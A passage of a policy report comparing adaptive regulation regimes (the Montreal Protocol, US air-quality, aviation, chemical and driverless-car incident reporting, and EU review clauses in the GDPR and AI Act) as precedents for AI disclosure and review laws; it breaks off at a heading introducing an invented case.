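| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

An adjustment also takes effect sooner than an amendment. The new CFC timetable, an adjustment, took effect in March 1991, about eight months after the London meeting. The parties added the two solvents by amendment, which needed ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992. A single country can take much longer to ratify. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali on another amendment, to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and which warm the climate. The United States did not ratify it until 2022.

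In 1990 Congress ordered EPA to speed up its phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals whenever the parties to the Montreal Protocol sped up theirs. In 1993 EPA moved the American end date to 1996 to match the parties' decision at Copenhagen. In the terms of the AI laws, the 1990 provision is a trigger clause whose condition is a decision at a treaty meeting.

The assessments were one of several reasons for the faster timetable. In March 1988, before the panels existed, an international group led by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. More than a year before the London meeting, European Community ministers called for a complete end to CFCs by 2000. In February 1992, after NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic, President George H. W. Bush promised to end American production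 by the end of 1995. The parties at Copenhagen therefore adopted a date that the United States, the largest consumer, had already accepted. The panels' contribution is easiest to see in details such as the decision to include the two solvents. The panels also gave negotiators a common set of calculations, so that they could argue about dates and money.

In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

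### Research on planned adaptive regulation

By the 2000s a small group of scholars had begun to ask why such arrangements were so rare. Oye and Petersen, who co-wrote the 2010 survey of American programs, later sat on the scientific committee of the IRGC conference with law professor Jonathan Wiener and engineer Granger Morgan. Environment, health and safety agencies ran 19 of the survey's 32 initiatives, other agencies, such as bank regulators, ran four, and nine were government-wide.

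Five programs combined a commitment to review with an organized search for evidence: air-quality standards, the safety certification of aircraft, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and two sets of nutrient recommendations, one for people and one for animals. McCray and colleagues call the drug program a weak form of planned adaptation, and both nutrition programs had lost their regular funding by 2010. That leaves air quality and aviation as the strong cases. All five separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule, and the National Academies, a private scientific body, take part in four of them.

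The environmental economist Lori Bennear and Wiener have since studied when this approach is worthwhile. In their slides, *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, they distinguish planned adaptation, in which a regulator has to act before the rule changes, from "intrinsic" adaptation, in which the rule changes without the regulator. Their example of intrinsic adaptation is a reserve of carbon permits in the trading scheme of several northeastern states, which goes on sale when the permit price reaches a set level. Such a rule adapts quickly, but only in the way its designers foresaw. They recommend it where officials already have enough data to set the threshold. If the balance of costs and benefits is unlikely to change much, they see no need for an adaptive rule.

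They looked more widely in a 2021 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), their summary of the report in The Regulatory Review, counts at least 20 federal statutes that require a review at fixed intervals, and at least 20 that call for one "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies often don't carry out these reviews. Staff they interviewed said a review was more likely if a statute required it and specified the interval. The statutes rarely explain the interval. In principle, it should be shorter where knowledge changes quickly and longer where reviews are expensive.

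Careless drafting weakens some review requirements. Congress ordered periodic reviews of the renewable fuel program without saying how often EPA should do them, and one of the three subjects it listed refers to a subsection that does not exist. EPA treats that part as having no effect.

Bennear and Wiener describe several drawbacks of periodic review. Staff who look back at an old rule have less time for new ones that Congress or the president wants, and they may expose mistakes in their own earlier work. Like sunset clauses, periodic review makes it harder for companies and households to plan. Some firms might put off complying, hoping the next review will relax the standard. But a known review date can also make a rule easier to pass, because people who doubt it know they will get another chance. The 1987 ozone agreement fits this account. Bennear and Wiener's evidence comes mainly from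 documents and interviews with agency staff, so it is more useful for explaining why reviews happen than for judging whether the revised rules were an improvement.

### What the successful programs had in common

The air-quality and ozone programs both had standing expert panels that settled what the evidence showed before anyone voted. These panels seem to matter more than the deadline alone. The Clean Air Act also orders EPA to review its technology standards for toxic air pollutants every eight years, and citizens can sue over those deadlines too, but this program has no equivalent advisory committee. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that EPA had often missed the deadlines and lacked both money and data on how well the standards were working. EPA issued a standard for pulp and paper mills in 1998 but did not publish the revised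 rule until 2012. The comparison is imperfect, because EPA has to cover more than 180 toxic pollutants from many kinds of source, compared with six pollutants under the air-quality program.

American courts have made EPA finish its reviews, though usually years late. No court enforces Article 6, but the parties to the protocol meet every year, and the secretariat puts the assessment on the agenda. Each body that receives the evidence can also change the limits itself. The EPA administrator does this by regulation, without needing Congress to act, and the parties do it by adjustment, without needing their parliaments' approval. The European Commission has a similar power to amend lists in the AI Act. In every case the power covers only what the original text covers, so the parties could not use adjustment to add hydrofluorocarbons.

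### When companies hold the evidence

Both systems had an advantage that most disclosure laws lack, because polluters could not keep the evidence to themselves. State monitors measure the air, registries record deaths, and researchers can study how the two are related. The ozone layer is even easier to inspect, because a CFC released anywhere mixes into the whole atmosphere. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and their colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that governments said they had stopped making, had risen by about a quarter after 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Official production reports had not shown any of this, and emissions fell after the finding was published.

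An AI developer's internal test results and incident logs have no such outside check. A review committee could assess only what the company had recorded and what the law made it hand over. The committee might not know to ask for a worrying result, and an advocacy group playing the Lung Association's role for AI would have little evidence to take to court. A committee could commission its own tests, as governments did for the atmosphere, but it would need access to the models.

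Companies' interests also affect the evidence they provide. Some CFC producers expected to sell the replacements, so a faster phase-out could help them, and the engineers on the technology panel had reason to report that substitutes were ready. A company whose evidence would lead only to a stricter limit on its main product has the opposite incentive. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine proposed addressing this problem for drugs with a new review of each new medicine after five years on the market and a public-private body to fund the studies, so that manufacturers would help pay to find out whether their products were safe. McCray and his co-authors point out that none of the other programs they studied shifted any of that burden to the regulated industry.

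Economic theory offers a way to regulate without seeing a developer's private evidence. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer who learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits while deciding whether to continue. The regulator does not know what the developer might learn, so it looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. That policy leaves research untaxed up to a fixed quantity and stops it there. Below the cap, the developer stays as responsive as possible to what it learns. The model concerns taxes and limits rather than reporting duties, and a real regulator would still need some evidence to choose the cap.

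## Incident and hazard reporting in aviation, chemicals and driverless cars, 1975–2026

US authorities have collected reports of near misses in aviation since 1975, of chemical hazards since 1977 and of crashes involving automated cars since 2021. In aviation, reports and accident investigations have often led to new rules. Chemical reports have rarely done so, and the car reports have so far led to investigations and recalls but not to a standard for automated driving.

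### Aviation: near misses and accidents

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn those of other airlines.

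The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a program for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so within months the FAA asked NASA, which has no authority over them, to run the program. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

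People now file around 100,000 reports a year with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals can't show how often a problem occurs. NASA can alert the FAA or a manufacturer to a hazard, but it can't make them act.

A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975. It determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it can't make rules either. To give its recommendations some force, Congress requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to answer each one in writing within 90 days. The answer must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the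 deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires regular updates on those still open. The Secretary also reports to Congress every year. Under *49 U.S.C. § 1135*, as reproduced by FindLaw, the NTSB then has 90 days to send its comments on that report to the responsible committees.

Recipients usually accept the NTSB's safety recommendations. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for every year from 1988 to 2008, apparently for all kinds of transport. The rates vary so little that they are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year. Pimentel, reporting on an FAA fact sheet, gives about 80 percent for the FAA alone. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable in 2025, a rate of 88 percent. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* counts 1,396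 recommendations to the FAA since 2000 and finds that nearly a quarter ended in unacceptable action or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

These rates leave out recommendations that are still open, and some stay open for years. NTSB's *Status Definitions* also explains that the board does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. An 80 percent rate therefore measures how often recipients did roughly what the board asked, not how many lives that saved.

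Many recommendations lead to changes in manuals rather than regulations. After a DHC-3 seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in 2022, the NTSB's recommendations led to better inspection criteria and clearer assembly instructions for that model.

A longer series of steps led from a crash in Colombia to an FAA rule. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, and only four people survived. The plane had a ground-proximity warning device, which the FAA had required on large airliners after the TWA crash. But the device measured the plane's height above the ground directly below, so it warned the crew only seconds before they reached the steep ridge. A newer version compared the plane's position with a stored map of the terrain and could give about a minute's warning. In October 1996 the NTSB recommended that the FAA examine the new equipment and require it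 if it worked. The FAA proposed a rule in August 1998 and issued it in March 2000, and airlines had until March 2005 to refit older aircraft. The process took more than nine years from the crash to full compliance, even though the two agencies agreed and the equipment was already on sale. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* also credits the crash with better terrain markings on aviation charts.

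### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 percent within ten years. The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue it. Its members studied past accidents, chose safety measures, estimated how much risk each would remove, and tracked whether airlines carried them out. Most of the measures were voluntary. CAST claims that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

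Flying became safer. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. But how much of the improvement was due to CAST is unknown. Fatal crashes are so rare that the measured improvement depends on the starting year. Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, while accidents involving US airliners killed one person in 1998. One of CAST's first measures was the terrain-warning equipment that the FAA was already making compulsory after Cali, so the same improvement can be credited to either the rule or the voluntary program. Accident rates also fell in other rich countries as airlines bought newer aircraft. CAST's measures went to the whole American industry, so there is no comparison group of airlines without them. The 83 percent therefore covers the whole change during the program, whatever caused it.

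The system has also failed to use warnings it already had. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. NTSB investigators found that the FAA's data for October 2021 to December 2024 contained 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. Pilots had also reported such encounters through voluntary programs. The FAA closed the stretch of helicopter route involved only after the collision, when the NTSB made an urgent recommendation.

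The board's final investigation led to many more recommendations. According to The Air Current, the FAA agreed in its 2026 reply to evaluate the number of hourly arrivals at the airport, but it will not decide on any change until it completes an analysis in 2027. The NTSB has also pressed Congress. It published a comparison of two bills showing that the ROTOR Act required the cockpit equipment the board had recommended for displaying nearby traffic, while the ALERT Act did not.

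### Chemicals: a duty to report and little power to act

Unlike NASA's voluntary system, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) makes reporting mandatory. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a "substantial risk" to health or the environment. EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. A company is exempt only if it knows that EPA already has the information.

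Many companies did not report what they should have. In 1991 EPA offered reduced penalties to those that searched their files, and more than a hundred of them sent in over 10,000 studies and reports. DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, but it did not tell EPA, which found out in 2001 from a lawyer who was suing the company. DuPont settled EPA's case in 2005 for $16.5 million.

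EPA also found it hard to act on the reports it did receive. The 1976 law let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without testing. To restrict one, EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", weigh the benefits of a restriction against its cost, and choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. If EPA lacked the data to show this, it could issue a formal rule requiring companies to run tests, but only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that companies made it in large amounts.

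Asbestos showed how heavy this burden was. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA ordered a staged ban on almost all asbestos products. In October 1991 the federal appeals court in New Orleans overturned most of it. The court found that EPA had not shown a ban was the least burdensome way of controlling the risk, because it had not worked out what milder restrictions would achieve. The judges also objected to the cost, which for three of the products was $200–300 million to save about seven lives. EPA did not restrict another existing chemical under this power until 2019. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that EPA had limited only five existing chemicals in almost thirty years, including PCBs, which the statute required it to ban.

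A report could still lead to change if the company cooperated. In 1998, 3M told EPA that it had found PFOS, a chemical used in its Scotchgard products, in the blood of the general population. EPA asked for more data, and in May 2000 the company announced that it would stop making PFOS. In 2002 EPA issued rules requiring companies to notify the agency before they resumed making or importing the chemical for most uses. The report clearly led to the rules, but they mainly prevented a return to production that 3M had already agreed to end.

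### The 2016 chemical reform

Congress removed the least-burdensome test with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016. EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must issue a rule that removes the risk, normally within two years, and may consider cost only in choosing among rules. EPA can also order companies to run tests without making a formal rule first. Congress took much of the reform from the air-quality program, including deadlines for each evaluation and the right of outsiders to sue when EPA misses them.

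EPA finished most of its first ten evaluations late. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the United States. By the end of that year it had also issued rules restricting four other chemicals, including the degreaser trichloroethylene. The Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it would reconsider the asbestos ban, but dropped that plan in July.

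The reform is a rough test of what legal power adds, because EPA's power to act increased and more rules followed, while the duty to report substantial risks stayed almost the same. But the new rules don't show that EPA had started to make better use of companies' reports, because Congress told it to take its first ten chemicals from an existing list of concerns, and doctors had known for decades that asbestos was dangerous. In November 2021 The Intercept reported that EPA had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since the start of 2019 and had made only one easily available to the public. EPA resumed publishing them the next year.

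### Driverless cars: reporting before there were standards

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for parts such as brakes and lights, and it can order the recall of cars with a dangerous defect. In 2021 it had no standard for how well an automated car must drive, and it began to collect evidence before writing one. This makes its approach the closest precedent for the AI disclosure laws.

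The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used its existing power to demand information, so it needed neither a new statute nor a formal rule. It served its Standing General Order on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The companies must report certain crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and brake but requires the driver to pay attention throughout, and automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions.

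NHTSA has amended the order three times.

| Version | Main terms |
| --- | --- |
| June 2021 | Companies report serious crashes within one day and update the report after ten |
| August 2021 | No change of substance |
| April 2023 | Companies get five days to report less serious crashes, such as those where only an air bag deployed |
| April 2025 | Companies get five days for serious crashes too; they report minor crashes of automated driving systems monthly, and no longer report some with under $1,000 of damage |

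The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs for three years, and a company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports speculation at the start of the second Trump administration that NHTSA would repeal the order, but the agency relaxed it instead.

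NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, from about 110 companies. It based the 2025 changes on its experience of reading these reports. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), staff often did not follow up a report for several days, so a one-day deadline gained little, and duplicate reports of the same crash sometimes confused them. The agency also concluded that reports of minor collisions rarely gave it anything to act on. NHTSA was able to revise the order quickly because it had the power to change it and collected and analyzed the evidence itself. But the changes concerned how companies report crashes and set no requirements for how the cars drive. They also made the order less demanding, as the industry had asked.

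### Investigations and recalls

Some investigations clearly started with the reports. In October 2024 NHTSA opened one into about 2.4 million Teslas after identifying four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust while the company's "Full Self-Driving" software was in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In May 2024 it had opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo over 22 incidents, some of which it knew about from reports under the order. Several cars had hit gates or chains. Waymo updated its software and, in May 2025, recalled 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA closed the case that July.

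The largest recall is harder to attribute to the order. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks that drivers using Autopilot were paying attention. NHTSA had opened the investigation behind the recall in August 2021 because of eleven crashes at emergency scenes, most of which happened before the order existed. Reports under the order later added to the evidence.

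The duty to report also gave NHTSA a way to punish concealment. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled 950 cars, paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024, and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened another inquiry, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), because Tesla had filed some reports months after the crashes.

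These cases are only examples, and the agency gives no total. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a request to renew the paperwork approval for the order, NHTSA claims that the driver-assistance reports have "informed numerous NHTSA investigations". The federal form for such requests includes a question about how the agency has actually used the information. NHTSA's answer describes the purpose of the reports and names no investigation or recall.

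The investigations can also be slow. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, but an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had missed its targets for all five types of investigation examined.

### The missing driving standard

By November 2026, more than five years after the first order, NHTSA had not issued a performance standard for automated driving. In July it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for one (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026). The crash reports could not supply all of that data because companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far they drive. A company with many crashes may simply have more cars on the road. Several commenters asked for mileage data in 2026, but the agency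 refused because the order is meant to find defects, not to compare systems. It can request mileage during an investigation.

NHTSA's rulemaking has responded more to the design of driverless cars than to their crashes. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a June proposal to let driverless cars do without a brake pedal, which the existing standard requires. On the same day, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary program for evaluating automated vehicles. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes an October proposal on lighting that would remove some requirements for manual controls and standardize optional marker lamps.

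A new safety requirement may come from evidence other than the crash reports the order requires. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road. The order doesn't require operators to report incidents without a crash, such as a car blocking an ambulance. If NHTSA makes a rule on such interference, it will have relied largely on complaints, press coverage and first responders.

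Even the plan to make the crash-reporting order permanent is late. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* gives November 2025 as the target for a proposal, but in May 2026 the agency was still planning it. Congress requires NHTSA to report twice a year on research and rulemaking on automated driving, and the agency sent the first report in January 2025. These reports do not oblige Congress to reply or NHTSA to finish a rule.

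### What investigators, duties and powers add

Investigators find out things that companies did not report or did not know. Ford learned of one fatal crash of a car using its BlueCruise driver assistance from a social media post two weeks afterward, and of another a month later when NTSB investigators contacted it (Consumer Reports 2026, drawing on the NTSB's inquiry). Ford was collecting data from its cars, but not in a way designed to detect crashes. NHTSA's order requires a company to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, so a company that collects less data has less to report. Consumer Reports asked the agency to extend the duty to any company technically able to monitor its vehicles. NHTSA kept its definition, pointing out that notice can come from any source.

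A duty to respond helps only after someone has turned the reports into a recommendation. The FAA had 90 days to answer the NTSB's recommendations about helicopters near Reagan National, but it had no duty to answer the pilots who had reported the danger earlier. EPA has no general duty to answer substantial-risk reports, and NHTSA has none to answer crash reports. The 90-day deadline also applies to the NTSB's recommendations about automated cars.

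A regulator with recall power can act on a few reports, because it only has to show that a particular product is defective. To set a general standard, it has to decide how safe every product should be, and incident reports alone are rarely enough to decide that. The state office that receives critical safety incident reports under California's SB 53 cannot recall a model or set a standard.

Aviation has other advantages that a legislature can't easily copy. The public learns of a crash within hours, and a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, so competitors benefit from sharing warnings. A chemical may take decades to cause cancer, and the company that reports the first signs may lose a profitable product. Aviation's incentives probably explain part of its better record, since they would make airlines willing to report and to change even under a weaker law.

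## Review clauses in EU law from the GDPR to the AI Act, 2016–2024

Most new EU laws require the European Commission, the EU's executive, to evaluate them by a set date and report to the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, which pass EU laws together. By contrast, Congress designed each of the American review programs for one problem, such as smog or drug safety.

The Commission writes the review and, with few exceptions, is the only body that can propose a law to fix the problems it finds. Parliament can ask for a proposal but can't force one, though the EU treaties oblige the Commission to give reasons if it declines. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also amend parts of the law directly.

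### How review clauses became routine

*Review clauses in EU legislation* (Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2024) traces the practice of including these clauses to a 1997 OECD report on regulatory reform, a 2001 expert report for the EU and a 2003 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. In a second agreement, in 2016, the three institutions promised to systematically consider including review clauses in the laws they write. They also adopted the "evaluate first" principle, under which the Commission should study how an existing law has worked before designing a revision. The 2016 agreement is not legally binding.

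Parliament's research service, where Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke works, has kept a checklist of review clauses since 2014. Of the 240 laws that Parliament and the Council passed by the ordinary legislative procedure between January 2022 and September 2024, 178 contain one. Of those, 150 require a full review or evaluation, and the other 28 require only lighter work such as monitoring or a report on implementation.

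Review clauses often set deadlines too early. The Commission recommends collecting data for three or four years before an evaluation, but 40 of the 150 stronger clauses set a first deadline of only two years. Laws passed in a hurry often have no review clause. Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke found none in 28 of 37 emergency measures, many of which the Commission had also proposed without first assessing their likely effects.

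Parliament's checklist shows members which reports are due, but not how many arrive on time. The best count is in *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018), which examined reviews by four Commission departments between 2013 and 2016 and found that 69 of 85 were late, by just over a year on average. Full evaluations were about 16 months late. Some of the delay came from national governments that were slow to apply the law or send in data, but the Commission rarely explained the delays to legislators.

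Parliament and the Council were no quicker to use the reports. The auditors searched the agendas and minutes of the two bodies' committees and working parties for a reaction within six months of publication. Parliament had reacted to 17 of 77 reports and the Council to 27, and no law obliged either to respond. These figures understate the reports' influence because, as the auditors acknowledge, members can also use a report later or in another setting.

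The auditors also found a case in which the Commission overlooked its own findings. In a check of the rules for approving new cars, published in November 2013, the Commission acknowledged that the laboratory test might not represent real driving, so cars on the road could emit more than the legal limit. Two months later it published an impact assessment for a proposal to reduce vehicle emissions and left this finding out. In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. The 2013 check had identified the weakness in the test that made cheating worthwhile, though it had not detected any cheating. The EU began to require emissions tests on the road in 2017, after years of technical work that had started before the scandal.

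Formal compliance with the "evaluate first" principle has since improved. According to Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality-control body, found that 78 percent of revisions followed it in 2023. But Regelrådet, Sweden's better-regulation council, reports in *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025) that the board judged the quality of evaluations in 2024 to be the lowest it had ever seen. Many relied heavily on the opinions of small, self-selected groups.

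### The GDPR's two reports

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which controls how organizations handle personal data, passed in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. Its review clause, Article 97, required the Commission to report by May 25, 2020, and every four years after that. The Commission must look in particular at transfers of data to other countries and at cooperation between national data protection authorities. It must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources", and propose amendments "if necessary".

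Cooperation matters because one national authority leads each cross-border case. This is usually the authority of the country where the company has its main European office, so Ireland's authority leads on Google and Meta. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the others. If they object and the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all of them, settles the dispute. But each authority follows its own country's procedures, including its rules on what counts as a valid complaint and when the parties may see the file.

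The Commission published its first report in June 2020, a month late. It judged the law a success overall and thought it too early for firm conclusions, but noted that these procedural differences were hindering cooperation. The data protection board had made the same complaint in its February contribution to the review. The evidence came from the authorities that ran the system, which had a direct interest in fixing it.

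No proposal followed for three years. In October 2022 the board sent the Commission a "wish-list" of procedural changes, and the same month the Commission put a new law on its work program for 2023. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes GDPR enforcement procedure regulation* describes this as a reaction to the 2020 report. The European Commission (2023) mentioned both the report and the wish-list when it presented the proposal in July 2023. According to CR-online's *Additional Procedural Enforcement Rules for GDPR*, the board and the EU's data protection supervisor welcomed the proposal and recognized many of the board's suggestions in it.

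Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on cross-border GDPR complaints in November 2025. It sets common criteria for deciding whether a complaint is admissible, and time limits for investigations (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), it will apply from April 2, 2027, almost seven years after the Commission's first report on the GDPR.

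The 2020 report probably contributed to this law, since the Commission cited it and the law addresses the problem described there. But the report was not enough by itself. The Commission announced a proposal only after more than two years, during which complainants and several national authorities protested about slow cases, and the board made the most detailed suggestions. The second report could not have been a cause, because the Commission published it in July 2024, a year after making the proposal. In it, the Commission urged Parliament and the Council to pass the law quickly.

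The review changed how authorities handle cases but not companies' main duties. The Commission proposed revising those duties separately in November 2025, when it put forward amendments to the GDPR, partly to narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data. It presented the changes as simplification to make Europe more competitive. The 2024 report had called for stronger enforcement and more help for small firms, but not for a change to the definition.

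### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or grade students. It also requires that people be told when some other systems are AI, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

The AI Act's review clause, Article 112, copies several of the GDPR's phrases, including "other relevant bodies or sources", but is much longer. The table uses the text in the European Commission's *Article 112*.

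| Deadline | What the Commission must assess | How the rules could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year | The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | New legislation for the bans, a delegated act for the high-risk uses |
| August 2, 2028, then every four years | Whether to widen or add high-risk areas, change the transparency list or improve supervision | New legislation |
| August 2, 2028 | Whether the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, has enough powers and resources | New legislation for its powers, the budget for its resources |
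| August 2, 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | Revision of the codes, or new legislation |
| August 2, 2028, then every four years | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | Further measures, which may be binding |
| August 2, 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs an AI agency | New legislation, with a proposal attached "where appropriate" |
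| August 2, 2031 | How enforcement has worked | New legislation, again with a proposal "where appropriate" |

The annual assessment is unusually frequent for EU law and suits a fast-changing technology, but the first few assessments have little experience to draw on. Under the Act as adopted, the bans applied from February 2025, but the duties for the listed high-risk uses applied only from August 2026. According to the auditors, the Commission's guidelines call for at least three full years of data before an evaluation. The reports due in August 2028 would have had two years of data on the high-risk duties, but they will have only eight months because legislators postponed those duties to December 2027.

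Article 112 doesn't oblige Parliament or the Council to respond to these reports. The Commission must propose changes "if necessary", but it decides what is necessary. It has more discretion than the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who must explain any departure from the scientific committee's advice.

Private groups also have less power to enforce the Commission's deadlines than the American Lung Association has to enforce EPA's. EU treaties allow national governments, Parliament and the Council to sue the Commission for failing to act, but private groups can rarely do so. Sweden won such a case in December 2015, over criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. A law had required the Commission to adopt the criteria by delegated act two years earlier, but the Commission had delayed them to study their economic effects. It adopted the criteria for that law in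 2017. It is less clear that a court would intervene over a late report, because a report doesn't change anyone's legal position.

### Changing the lists

To add, remove or reword a ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU has to pass a new law, and the AI Act itself took more than three years to pass. The treaties let legislators delegate only "non-essential" parts of a law, and it would be hard to argue that an outright ban is non-essential.

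The AI Act doesn't say what evidence would justify a new ban, so the European Commission derived a test from the purpose of the existing bans. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) requires that a new or emerging practice undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing ban, and that other EU laws leave a gap. If both conditions are met, the Commission will "consider the need" for a proposal.

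High-risk uses are easier to change. Annex III of the Act lists them under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify a use by delegated act on two conditions:

1. The system is meant for use in one of the eight areas.
2. It poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that is equal to or greater than the risk from systems already on the list.

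To delete a use from the AI Act's high-risk list, the Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. The Commission can't add a ninth area to the list, however strong the evidence. An AI companion app that harmed lonely teenagers, for example, would probably fall outside all eight areas, and only new legislation could add it. The Commission doesn't have to report on the areas until August 2028.

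Article 97 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 97 of the GDPR, sets the terms for the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts under the Act, including its power to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models.

- **Length.** The power lasts five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on it at least nine months before it ends. It then renews itself for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end.
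- **Consultation.** The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts an act.
- **Objection.** Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council a qualified majority, meaning a large majority of governments that also represents most of the EU's population.
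- **Revocation.** Either body can withdraw the power at any time. Acts already in force stay in force.

Unlike a power under a sunset clause, this one continues past its five-year limit if nobody acts. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but not edit it, and they rarely block one. The Commission can therefore change the high-risk list much faster than Congress or a state legislature could amend a statute. But Article 7 permits changes without requiring them, so the Commission has no deadline for adding a new use even if an annual assessment finds that the use meets both conditions.

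The annual assessments are due only "until the end of the period" of the delegation. If the delegation renews automatically in 2029, the most natural reading is that the assessments continue too, but the article doesn't state this explicitly.

### An invented case

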